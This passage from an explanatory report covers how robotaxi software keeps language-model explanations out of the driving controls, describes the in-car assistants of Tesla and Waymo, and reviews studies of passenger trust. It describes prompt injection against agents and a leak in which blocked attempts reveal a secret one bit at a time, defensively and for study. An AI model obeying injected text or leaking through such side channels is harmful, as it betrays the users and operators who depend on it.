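A fixed list of directions can also be too coarse. It has no entry for waiting behind a van, for example. In one of VLAD's scenes, the route called for a left turn while pedestrians were crossing. The language model chose "proceed straight" and wrote that the car should postpone the turn until the road was clear. The planner received the direction without that condition. Gariboldi and colleagues report that the planner still slowed the car and avoided a collision.

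Despite its title, *Driving with Advice* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of instructions as an input to control. A language model combines one of five directions (straight, left, right or a lane change to either side) with one of four speed choices (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop), which makes 20 possible instructions. A second model generates the trajectory from that instruction, and its training rewards it for following the instruction, avoiding collisions and driving smoothly. The system scored 91.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, and 99.2 on the benchmark's collision measure.

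These results are good evidence that a language model can help a planner, but weaker evidence for feeding explanations back into one, because VLAD and *Driving with Advice* reduce the guidance to a short list before planning starts. Even then, the planner may not follow the guidance. *Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing systems often overlook whether the trajectory matches the language model's decision. Some of the benefit may also be available without any text during the drive. Hegde, Yasarla and colleagues (2025) use a language model to train a camera-based planner, which can then drive without the language model.

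### What drivers can tell a production car

Tesla's cars show how far one manufacturer had taken spoken instructions by late 2026. They use xAI's chatbot Grok as a voice assistant, and their driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes under a driver's supervision. In July 2026, drivers could add stops and change the route by voice during a trip, according to the Chinese technology report *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (IT之家, 2026). They sometimes had to switch on the turn signal early to influence which way FSD went at a junction.

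A Tesla owner wanted to direct his car to "the white house on the left, just past that SUV", as he would a human driver, because map pins were often in the wrong place. Tesla's head of AI replied that the company was working on it, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Slips* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had estimated in June that conversational control would take about three months.

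The features that arrived in the autumn mostly concerned other things:

- In September, Grok began to handle email, calendars and food orders, while starting FSD still required a touch on the screen, according to Teslarati's *Tesla integrates Grok Bot into its vehicles for the ultimate personal assistant* (2026).
- In October, passengers in the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, could use Grok for shopping and messages, and could already control functions such as climate and music by voice, Infobae's *Tesla activó un asistente de IA que hace compras y envía mensajes* (2026) reported.
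- On 21 November, Tesla announced FSD version 15 with a display that lets drivers "see & control" the planned drive. The announcement, which Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces, does not mention spoken driving instructions.

In these reports, a Tesla driver can choose by voice where to go, while FSD still decides when to change lanes or pull out. A spoken route change controls where the car goes, but the driving software still judges whether the gap in front of an oncoming car is large enough. Other manufacturers may divide these decisions differently.

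The line between comfort settings and driving controls is not always clear. Tesla's summer update let drivers fold the side mirrors and set the wipers to full speed by voice, according to El Balad's *تسلا تمنح Grok صلاحية التحكم في إعدادات السيارة* (2026). Both affect what a supervising driver can see, as headlights do. In a car with FSD, that driver remains responsible for the driving, according to Srugim's *טסלה משלבת את Grok ברכב*. The driver can also correct a misunderstood instruction, but a Cybercab passenger has no steering wheel or pedals to do this with.

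### A middle position: facts that can only filter

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, tested a narrower role for language in November 2026. Their language model does not recommend a manoeuvre. It states facts about the scene that engineers can check against a map or labelled objects, and a fixed program uses them to reject paths that the planner has already proposed:

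1. Drive-JEPA, a planner that the researchers left unchanged ("frozen"), proposes 32 four-second paths and scores them.
2. A language model fills in a fact sheet from three front cameras. It covers the free width on each side, the lanes, the traffic light and stop line, the vehicle ahead, other road users, and the free distance before the first required stop.
3. The program removes any path that breaks one of five rules. These concern the free width, the distance to other road users, oncoming lanes, red lights and the free distance.
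4. The car takes the highest-scoring path that remains. If every path breaks a rule, the planner's original choice stands.

In the van case, the rule against oncoming lanes would reject every pass, even on an empty road, so the taxi would wait until the van left. A false fact could remove a good path or fail to remove a bad one, but it could not add a path the planner had not proposed. The fallback in the last step is a weakness because the check has no effect when every option looks bad.

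The planner was kept frozen so that any change in driving had to come from the added parts. The results were scored out of 100 on navhard, a set of difficult scenes. The score combines progress, comfort and lane keeping, with heavy deductions for collisions and other serious failures.

| Use of the facts | Score | Score without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fact check | 43.6 | 41.2 |
| Fact check with exact facts from maps and labels | 45.6 | 41.2 |
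| Input to a learned model that re-ranks the paths | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| Input to a retrained part of the planner | 39.4 | 40.8 |

The fact check gained 2.4 points, but changing a path can help for reasons unrelated to the facts. Jain and colleagues tested this by changing the path in the same frames without using any facts. The fact check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, with a 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have contributed nothing. With exact facts, the margin was 3.6 points and the interval was entirely above zero. Correct facts can therefore help, though the study doesn't establish that the language model's facts do. The two learned models showed no benefit, but they were already weak, and a better design might use the facts well.

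In real scenes, the language model reported a clear road in one in five cases where the car had to stop, and it missed about a third of red lights. The fact check changed the path in 1,221 frames, but the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40 percent of them. Further training made the model more accurate on several kinds of fact, but the gain fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

Most of the improvement in the full system came from parts that used no language. A better path scorer and a memory of the previous plan raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8. Adding a limit based on the stated free distance raised the navhard score by another 0.3 points but lowered the score on navtest, a set of more ordinary scenes, by 2.0. The limit did help in the 344 navtest scenes where the frozen planner had already failed, but distances taken from other scenes helped about as much, so the benefit probably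 came from stopping earlier.

The fact check's main benefit is that engineers can audit it. Each intervention is based on a named fact and a named rule, which a reviewer can compare with the map. A hazard that the language model misses, or that isn't on the fact sheet, leaves no such record. The language model also ran offline, so the results don't include the delay it would cause in a moving car.

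### Internal reasoning and released messages

An explanation can be both advisory and faithful because the two requirements apply to different texts. The model generates internal reasoning before it plans, and a person later reads or hears the released message. The message is faithful only if the reasoning it reports helped to produce the trajectory, which requires a causal link from the internal reasoning to the car's motion. Advisory status forbids a causal link from the released message to that motion.

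Two functions describe the arrangement:

*a* = *f*(*x*, *r*)

*m* = *g*(*x*, *r*, *a*)

Here *x* stands for the sensor readings and other permitted inputs, *r* for the internal reasoning, *a* for the trajectory and *m* for the released message. The trajectory depends on the reasoning, and the message can depend on both. The message is not an input to *f*, and the software must also keep it out of *x* when it replans a tenth of a second later.

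For the taxi, *r* might be "Wait, because there may be a person behind the van", *a* a standstill, and *m* "The taxi is waiting because someone may be behind the van". Even if *r* and *m* were identical, it would matter which copy the planner receives.

Engineers can test the two requirements separately. The dependence test shows whether the trajectory uses *r*. To test whether *m* is only advisory, they can change it to "Pass the van" on its way to the screen and check that the trajectory stays exactly the same. This property is called non-interference, which means changing the content of one channel cannot change the output of another.

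### Where one-way flow is not enough

Blocking the released message from use as a control input does not prevent errors in the internal reasoning. If a VLA model wrongly generates "The oncoming lane is clear" before it plans, the sentence may still change the trajectory. The objections about vague wording and testing apply to this text too, and making the model's plans more faithful to its reasoning increases the harm a wrong sentence can do. Developers can limit the damage by restricting the reasoning to a short list of decisions or by checking the finished trajectory with software that does not use the text.

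One-way flow also doesn't make the message faithful. The trajectory may not depend on the reasoning, or the program that shortens the reasoning for passengers may leave out the possible person and mention only the van. In both cases, the message would not affect the planner, but the reader would get the wrong reason.

An explanation may still reach the planner indirectly. If one language model both drives and answers questions, its earlier answers may remain in the text it uses for the next plan. Engineers would have to remove those answers or use a separate model for conversation. If a company trains its next planner on stored decision records that include explanations, a wrong explanation from today can also influence driving months later, even though nothing in the car connected the explanation to the planner.

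An operator who believes a wrong message can also return its error to the planner by making a request based on it. If the ADS treats a request to pass as independent confirmation that the lane is clear, it again counts the same evidence twice. It can avoid this only by rechecking the lane with its own sensors before it moves.

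## How can software keep explanations from being executed?

Engineers can keep a car from executing its own explanations by running the driving software and the explaining software as separate processes and letting data flow from driving to explaining. The only data allowed back is a few fixed requests that people can use to help a stranded taxi, and the ADS checks each request before acting on it.

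### Publishing a copy of the decision

In each planning cycle, the driving process publishes a copy of its decision. When the car is behind the van, the copy might hold the scene's identifier, the time, the chosen option (wait), the rejected option (pass on the left) and the check that the rejected option failed (60 metres available, 84 needed). The explanation process turns these entries into a sentence for the passenger and a list of options for the operator.

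The explanation process must not work on the planner's own data. If the two processes shared memory, a fault in the explanation process could change a 60 to a 90, and the planner might then read the wrong number. The driving process also shouldn't wait for the explanation process to confirm that it received the data, because a crash there could delay the next trajectory.

Autoware already publishes reasons in roughly this way. Each planning module reports why it stops, slows, shifts or turns the vehicle, and a separate interface converts the reports into codes for outside applications. There are 20 codes for stopping and slowing, such as "crosswalk" and "traffic-signal". The van would probably appear as "route-obstacle", with the status "stopped", the stopping position and the distance to it.

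One-way flow keeps the text from affecting the car, but it doesn't make the text complete, because the conversion loses some reasons. When the car slows to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead, the responsible module labels its report "unknown", and the default software leaves it out. Under the specification, the nearest reason should also come first, but the default software lists reasons in a fixed order of modules. An application that displayed only the first entry could therefore show a passenger the less important of two reasons.

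### Removing write access

The explanation process should have permission to read the published copy but not to write to the planner or controller. Developers have to set these permissions deliberately, because some robot software lets any program publish on any channel by default.

Checking messages for dangerous wording is a weak safeguard. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses the same problem in agents, which are language models that use software tools. An agent asked to summarise an email may obey an instruction hidden in it, an attack known as prompt injection. Filtering out such instructions encourages attackers to find new wording, and the paper argues that it guarantees nothing. The paper favours restricting data according to where it came from.

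One way is Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the privileged model receives only references to the quarantined model's results, so it can pass a result on without reading it. In the taxi, the quarantined model would talk to passengers, and it could read anything they typed but would have no function for moving the car.

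Information-flow control is more flexible. It attaches a label to every piece of data and carries the label along when software copies the data or calculates with it. *SPA* (2026), another paper on agents, gives the classical integrity rule that less trustworthy data should not influence actions that require more trustworthy inputs. A generated sentence would carry a low-trust label, and the planner would reject any data with that label.

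Tracking labels correctly is difficult. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, that would look like this in a car:

1. A program sets "may pass" to true.
2. If the message mentions a person, the program sets "may pass" to false and gives the value a low-trust label.
3. The message doesn't mention a person, so the program skips step 2 and "may pass" stays true, without a label.

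The planner would accept the value even though it depends on the message. Another leak in CaMeL lay outside the tracked program. A policy check blocked some attempts to send a secret, but each block revealed one bit of it, and an ordinary retry loop could repeat the attempt until the whole secret had leaked. A car would have a comparable gap if a supervising program restarted the planner whenever the explanation process crashed, because a message that caused a crash would then affect the driving.

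Garby and colleagues built a small programming language that labels every value, and a computer checked their proofs about it. On a set of banking tasks, their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. The research did not involve vehicles, but it shows that separation can also block legitimate work.

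### Checking requests on the way back

An operator who wants the taxi to pass the van can choose from a short list of actions, such as keep waiting, pass the obstacle, take another street or pull over. Each choice produces a structured request with fixed fields. The request should not include a comment field that the planner reads, because free text could then influence how the car drives.

Take the earlier case in which option 41-B, passing on the left, is open for three seconds while the next oncoming car closes from 120 metres to 84. When the operator's request arrives, the ADS makes three checks:

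1. **Identity.** A digital signature must show who sent the request, and that operator must be assigned to this taxi and allowed to make this kind of request.
2. **Expiry.** The ADS measures the three seconds on its own clock, so a wrong clock in the office doesn't matter. It also refuses a request number that it has already used, in case the network delivers the same message twice.
3. **Present safety.** The ADS confirms that the van is still there, measures the gap again and plans the manoeuvre under its usual hard limits.

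If the operator presses the button after one second and the network takes 0.4 seconds, the oncoming car is still 103 metres away and the request can go through. If the operator presses it after 2.8 seconds, the request arrives at 3.2 seconds, when the car is 82 metres away, and fails both the expiry check and the safety check.

The ADS needs both checks. The oncoming car might speed up after one second, making a request unsafe before it expires. Or the car might turn off the road, leaving the lane clear after the request has expired. The ADS should still refuse that late request, because the operator approved a scene that has since changed, but it can immediately offer a new option.

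A fixed format does not guarantee any of these checks. In Autoware's unreleased cooperation interface, an operator can answer "activate" or "deactivate" for a particular scene, and that answer replaces the planning module's decision. In the documentation's example, the module decides against a lane change because of an obstacle, and the operator forces it anyway. Under the interface's "required" policy, the module takes the cautious option until an operator answers.

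Later checks can't make up for a missing safety check. At the control stage, Autoware can cap excessive commands, limit sudden acceleration or steering, and ignore commands in the wrong mode, but a smooth swerve into the path of an oncoming car could pass all of these checks.

A stricter rule would let the taxi pass only if the operator and the planner agreed. But if the planner had mistaken an empty bag for a solid object, the taxi would stay put no matter how often the operator asked it to go. The operator could solve this with a separate request to treat that one object as passable. The ADS could accept the operator's judgment about the bag and still check for oncoming cars.

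Some systems for agents relax their rules for very small messages, such as yes-or-no values, on the grounds that these can have only limited influence. Garby and colleagues warn that a reviewer then can't tell whether a particular value was harmless. The case for relaxing the rules is even weaker for cars, because one bit of information is enough to send a taxi into the oncoming lane, and a choice among four buttons carries two.

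### Defining non-interference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) precisely defines the separation that the one-way design aims for. It models a system as a machine that receives commands from users, which can be people or programs, and sends outputs back. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

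Let *w* be any sequence of commands, and let *p*(*w*) be the same sequence with all of group *G*'s commands deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, for every *w*,

out(*w*, *u*) = out(*p*(*w*), *u*)

where out(*w*, *u*) is what *u* sees after the sequence *w*. In the taxi, *G* is the explanation process and *u* is the vehicle controller, which "sees" trajectories. Suppose the sequence consists of a camera image, the message "Waiting behind a van" and another camera image. If an engineer deletes the message, the controller must still receive the same trajectory.

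For a single planning cycle, let *x* be the driving state, *e* and *e*′ any two released messages, and *C* the control output. Non-interference then requires

*C*(*x*, *e*) = *C*(*x*, *e*′)

This follows from Goguen and Meseguer's definition. If deleting a message never changes the output, then *C*(*x*, *e*) and *C*(*x*, *e*′) both equal the output with no message, so they equal each other.

The state *x* includes everything that is allowed to affect the plan, including sensor readings, the route, the previous trajectory, the planner's internal reasoning and its random seed. It excludes all previously released messages. Because the original definition applies to every sequence of commands, engineers must apply the equation to whole stretches of driving as well as to single cycles.

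Structured requests are a deliberate exception. Goguen and Meseguer call such an arrangement channel control, in which two groups can communicate only through a named set of commands. If *q* is a structured request, the condition becomes

*C*(*x*, *e*, *q*) = *C*(*x*, *e*′, *q*)

The request can change the trajectory, but the planner handles it the same way regardless of the wording on the operator's screen. The conditional version of the definition also covers refusals. If a request has expired, the trajectory must be the same as if nobody had sent it.

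Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to trust a component to break the rules at will, and wanted a precise rule for it instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a similar benefit in agent software, where people can audit declared exceptions. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition does not cover authentication, so the identity check needs its own design and tests.

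### Testing the released message

Engineers test non-interference by replaying a recorded scene with the same sensor data, software version and random seed, and changing only the released message. Unlike in the dependence test, the trajectory should stay exactly the same.

| Version | Released message | What a different trajectory would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run twice | "The taxi is waiting because someone may be behind the van." | The replay itself is not repeatable |
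| Blanked | No text | The planner needs a message to be present |
| Negated | "The taxi is not waiting, because nobody is behind the van." | The planner uses the message's meaning |
| Swapped | "The taxi is turning left because the light is green." | The planner uses a manoeuvre or object named in the message |

Repeating the original matters because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which may shift a trajectory slightly. If two identical runs differ by two millimetres, a two-millimetre shift after a change of text is not evidence that the text affected the trajectory. Engineers should remove this variation first, since an average shift near zero could hide one scene in which the taxi pulled out.

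Each replay should also run for many planning cycles, so that a stored message has time to affect a later plan. At ten plans a second, a ten-second replay covers 100 plans. Deliberately connecting the message to the planner in one run helps check the test itself. If the trajectory still doesn't change, the test may be unable to detect such a connection.

Passing the test doesn't prove non-interference, because the definition covers every possible message. If 3,000 randomly chosen messages change nothing, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 messages of that kind would change anything, but a rare phrase still could. Showing that the software has no route from the message to the planner is stronger evidence. Goguen and Meseguer point out that this requires showing both that the design meets the rule and that the code follows the design.

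### What the test misses

The replay may not reveal that text and planning compete for computing time. Suppose the planner needs 60 of the 100 milliseconds available for each decision and must wait for a text generator on the same processor. At Alpamayo-R1's speed of about 1.75 milliseconds per token, a 20-token message brings the total to 95 milliseconds. A 40-token message brings it to 130, so the trajectory arrives late. The trajectories would still be identical, so a test that compared only them would not detect the delay. Engineers therefore need to record arrival times on the car's own computer or give the planner its own processor.

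Garby and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit. It covers programs whose output varies at random, as a language model's does, but it does not address whether a run finishes. It is a serious failure if a run never finishes and a moving car receives no trajectory.

The test also can't detect how logs affect later training, because it keeps the planner's network fixed. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which tracks how text spreads through agent software, treats stored and reused content as a separate kind of influence that an auditor has to trace. Each explanation in the taxi's decision record needs a label showing that a model generated it, so that the team training the next planner can leave it out, or at least include it knowingly.

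Finally, the replay doesn't include people. Goguen and Meseguer also left out information that users get outside the system, such as what an operator hears from a colleague. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that text can distort an agent's judgment even when the agent doesn't mistake it for a command, and the same is true of a human operator. If the operator's screen omits the person behind the van, the operator may send a request to pass that meets every requirement on format, identity and expiry. The present-safety check then has to catch the mistake, which it can do only if the sensors detect the person behind the van.

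### Gemini in Waymo: the recovered prompt

Waymo, for example, separates its conversational in-car assistant, which uses Google's language model Gemini, from its automated driving system, the Waymo Driver. The public evidence comes from an unreleased prompt and a later product, and Waymo may have changed the instructions in between.

According to ForkLog's *Waymo to Integrate Google’s Gemini AI Assistant into Self-Driving Cars*, the researcher Jane Manchun Wong posted on 24 December 2025 that she had found the system prompt in Waymo's app. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This one was version 1.5 and had more than 1,200 lines. The Decoder's *Waymo's leaked system prompt reveals a 1,200-line rulebook* reports that most rules paired a trigger with a response, often with examples of right and wrong answers.

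Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* lists all 12 functions that the prompt gave the assistant, none of which changed the car's speed, steering or route. Ten concerned the cabin lights, music, temperature and fan, one called rider support, and one looked up the car's current location.

Under the prompt, the assistant also had to refuse driving requests. If a rider asked it to go faster or turn, it had to explain that it couldn't control the Waymo Driver. If a rider wanted to get out early, the assistant pointed them to the "Pull over" button on the screen. The rider had to confirm after pressing the button and could still cancel afterwards.

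Another rule forbade the assistant to explain, confirm, deny or comment on what the Waymo Driver was doing at that moment. A rider who asked why the car had stopped behind a delivery van would have received a general assurance about safety. The rule applied even though the assistant may have had some live data. In one example, the location function returned a street name and an empty field for the current speed.

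Waymo did not confirm that it would release this version. Wong quotes its spokesperson as telling TechCrunch that features under trial "may or may not come to our rider experience".

### The released assistant

Waymo released a beta version in July 2026 for the Ojai, its purpose-built robotaxi (9to5Google, 29 July 2026). Digital Trends' *Waymo wants your next robotaxi ride to feel less like a taxi* calls it the first official rollout of Gemini in Waymo's commercial service and distinguishes it from the earlier discoveries in the app.

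Riders press an icon to start Waymo's in-car assistant, then ask it to change the temperature or answer questions about the journey and the neighbourhood. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, the assistant has no access to real-time driving data. Riders can ask it by voice to pull over, but it does not otherwise control the vehicle's movement or routing.

| | Recovered prompt, version 1.5 | Released beta, July 2026 |
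|---|---|---|
| Cabin controls | Lights, music, temperature, fan | Yes, including temperature |
| Pull-over | Sent the rider to a button | Accepts a spoken request |
| Other driving requests | Refused by instruction, and no function for them | No control of movement or routing |
| Driving data | Location, and possibly speed | No real-time driving data |
| Comment on current driving | Forbidden | No rule published in the announcement |

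The spoken pull-over request is the most important difference, because a rider's words can now lead the car to stop. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes the assistant as operating "entirely independently of the Waymo Driver", which is too strong in the strict sense of non-interference. Waymo's description fits channel control better, with pull-over as the one permitted request.

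InsideEVs' *Entra, parla, rilassati* reports that the assistant forwards a pull-over request to the trip system and does not directly control the driving. That would match the design for structured requests, but the wording is the outlet's own. Waymo's announcement doesn't describe how the car checks the request or whether the rider must confirm it. Confirmation would help if the assistant misheard a rider, but the Waymo Driver would still need to find a safe place to stop.

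### Which barrier is strongest?

The two versions of the assistant illustrate three barriers between a conversation and the car's controls. The barriers appear here from least to most effective at keeping an explanation of a driving decision from affecting the car.

| Barrier | How it works | How it can fail | Can the assistant still explain the driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A prompt tells the model to refuse | The model misapplies the rule or follows other text | Yes, unless the prompt forbids it |
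| Missing function | The model has no way to send a driving command | Developers add a function, or other software acts on the text | Yes, if it can read the decision |
| Missing data | The model never receives the driving decision | Developers add a data feed | No, it can only guess or speak in general terms |

An instruction is the weakest method because the model has to interpret it correctly every time. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* notes that agents can't reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions hidden in what they read. Long prompts can also contradict themselves. One rule in the recovered prompt told the assistant to carry out the most likely action when a rider's wish was clear, but in the accompanying example, the approved response to a rider who complained of the cold was to ask what temperature the rider wanted.

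If an assistant lacks a function, it cannot perform that action, however the model interprets a request. The assistant in the recovered prompt had no function for making the car go faster. If a rider had persuaded it to agree to drive faster, it would have made a false promise, and the car would have kept its speed.

An assistant without data on the car's driving decisions cannot explain them wrongly, which prevents even the indirect effects of a faulty explanation. But the lack of data does not block commands. The released assistant has no real-time driving data and can still request a pull-over, so a car also needs limits on the functions its assistant can call.

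An assistant that can't see the planner's decision can't explain it faithfully. If a rider mentions a van and asks why the taxi is waiting, the assistant could reply that the van is probably in the way, but it would be guessing from the rider's own words. If it had a read-only copy of the decision and no function for driving, it could give the planner's reason but couldn't move the car.

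## What should passengers be told, and does it help them?

An explanation may not help the passenger, even when nobody can turn it into a command. A message to a robotaxi passenger can have four aims: to make them comfortable, to help them understand what the car is doing, to build warranted trust, and to help them recognise when to ask for help or a stop. Trust is warranted when it matches how well the car drives.

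A message that serves one aim can harm another. "Everything is fine" may calm a passenger behind the delivery van, but it explains nothing and may discourage them from calling support if the taxi is stuck. "The taxi has stopped because someone may be behind the van" explains more but may cause some worry. Most experiments measure comfort or trust. A higher trust score counts as a success in many of them, although it would be a bad result if the car were driving badly.

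### "How" and "why" messages

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested different messages on 64 university students in a driving simulator. The students steered along a 12-kilometre course, and the car braked automatically for sudden obstacles. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard no message.

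Students who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Those who heard only the action ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car had taken charge, so they paid less attention to steering. If so, an accurate message led drivers to rely on the car too much.

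They tested six measures of driving and found a difference only in this one, so the result is less certain than it looks. Their finding that the combined message made drivers anxious is weaker still, because they state that higher scores on the emotional scale are better but describe the group with the higher score as less positive.

Robotaxi passengers don't steer and so can't drift off the road, which makes the finding about reasons more likely to apply to them than the finding about safety. The Stanford dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* adds some evidence from outside the simulator, since two of its four experiments used a real car on public roads, with messages on a display. Across all four, advance alerts eased anxiety, but too much information overwhelmed people.

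### Before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 participants in a simulator in which the car did all the driving. Each person experienced four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by a chance to approve or reject the action. Participants trusted the car more and had a stronger preference for it when it explained its actions beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, said that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much", according to DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*.

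Late explanations may still help people feel they understand the car. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and others in which the car asked the driver to take over and gave the reason afterwards. The explanation did not significantly raise trust, but people felt they understood the system better. A passenger whose taxi has just braked hard may want to know why, even if the answer doesn't change their opinion of the car.

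Advance messages can turn out to be false in real traffic, a problem that a scripted simulator does not reveal. The simulated car always did what the researchers had programmed, but a real planner may change its plan within a tenth of a second. If the taxi announces that it is about to pass the van and an oncoming car then appears, the announcement becomes false. It is safer to announce the manoeuvre as the taxi starts it, for example when it switches on its indicator, which still gives the passenger a second or two of warning.

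### What a wrong explanation does to confidence

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of errors in explanations. They showed 232 people in the United States simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds. Each participant watched nine scenarios three times, with identical driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version wrongly named a cyclist as the reason, and a third also misstated the action: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

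| Average rating | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Chose to rely on the car rather than drive | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Confidence in the driving fell by 1.5 points when only the reason was wrong, even though the car drove just as well. A passenger who sees a pedestrian but hears about a cyclist can reasonably wonder whether the car has recognised what is in front of it. Among messages that misstated the action, confidence was about half a point lower when the action described would have caused a crash.

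Participants' general trust in automated vehicles hardly changed over the session, so the damage may be limited to the situation in which the error occurs. The study's design may also have exaggerated the effect, because anyone who watches the same scene three times with three different explanations is likely to notice that some are wrong.

Participants could also see the real cause in the video, so the experiment covers only errors that a passenger can catch. If the taxi stopped for a possible person behind the van and the message mentions only the van, the passenger sees a van and the wrong reason looks right. Kaufman and colleagues' results give no reason to expect confidence to drop in that case. Kaufman and colleagues cite other research in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and still believe the system.

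### Do riders want only brief status messages?

Some evidence supports the view that riders have little interest in causes and would be content with a few words on a screen. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) used a virtual reality headset to put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. One voice agent spoke at every event. The other spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a fixed plan based on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Both agents used the same recorded messages. The table gives ratings from 1 to 7, and each pair starts with the rating for the agent that spoke at every event.

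| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective agent | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Spoke at once | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Spoke 20 s later | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
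| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Spoke 20 s later | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Passengers clearly found the selective agent less intrusive. Delaying a message did little harm, because it was still useful 20 seconds later. Silence did more harm, even when passengers could see the pedestrian for themselves. One participant explained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Small differences in the table may not be meaningful, because the ratings for the emergency vehicle differ by half a point even though both agents did exactly the same thing.

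Average trust was almost the same for both agents (4.95 and 4.96), but participants differed. Those who already trusted automated vehicles tended to trust the selective agent's decisions more, while those with little trust preferred to hear about every event (a correlation of 0.72). A single level of detail therefore won't suit everyone, and nervous passengers may need messages most.

Brief messages can also leave passengers on real rides unsure what is happening. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and took 22 rides themselves. One user was in a robotaxi that met another at a turn, and neither moved for what he estimated as 10 or 20 minutes. The screen kept showing "there is a car ahead". The message was true, but he could not tell from it whether the car was waiting normally or stuck. Another user saw "sensor lost"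 on the dashboard, didn't know what it meant, and said it could have scared a more nervous person.

Brief messages therefore seem to suit events that last a few seconds. During a long stop, passengers may also wonder whether anyone knows about it and what they can do. Deng and He also cite a study in which detailed written explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents.

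Their own evidence consists of recollections, and they did not compare different messages. Most of the experiments that did compare them used simulators or videos, where nobody can get hurt or be delayed. Participants were also young. The average age was between 21 and 27 in each of the four experiments with published ages, and everyone Deng and He interviewed was under 30.

### Fluent but false reassurance

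A language model can give a calm, well-phrased answer even when it has no information about the stop. *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025) compared a ChatGPT-based agent with a pre-scripted one in a study of drivers. Affective trust, the emotional side of trust, rose from 2.63 to 3.77 with the ChatGPT agent. Cognitive trust, which concerns competence and reliability, was 4.82 against 4.64, a difference that could be due to chance. Conversation can make people feel closer to an agent without giving them more reason to rely on it.

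This matters more when the agent appears to be the driver. In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) notes that many cabin agents present themselves as the car itself, although they are separate from the driving system. An agent without access to the system's decisions can only comment from outside, as another passenger might, but it speaks with the vehicle's authority. Hardin argues, without experimental evidence, that passengers may rely on it too much and may feel betrayed when they discover the separation. He proposes a study in which some passengers would be told during the ride how closely the agent is connected to the driving system, to measure how their trust changes.

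Using separate voices for driving and entertainment may not solve the problem. In an experiment Hardin cites, separate voices made no significant difference to trust, although the agents had no human-like appearance.

Reassurance is useful only if passengers are less likely to get it when something is wrong. Suppose 2 in 100 long stops need human help. If an assistant answers "Everything is fine" every time, a passenger who hears this still has a 2 percent chance of needing help. Now suppose the car shows "waiting behind a van" in 90 percent of ordinary stops but in only 30 percent of stops that need help. Per 100 long stops, the message would appear in an average of 88.2 ordinary stops and 0.6 that need help. A passenger who sees it would then have about a 0.7 percent chance of needing help, which is a reason to relax. These figures are invented, but the comparison applies to any general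 assurance. "You are safe" will sometimes be false, because some robotaxi riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*).

### Silence, fixed messages or open questions

An operator can choose among three policies for what the car tells its passengers.

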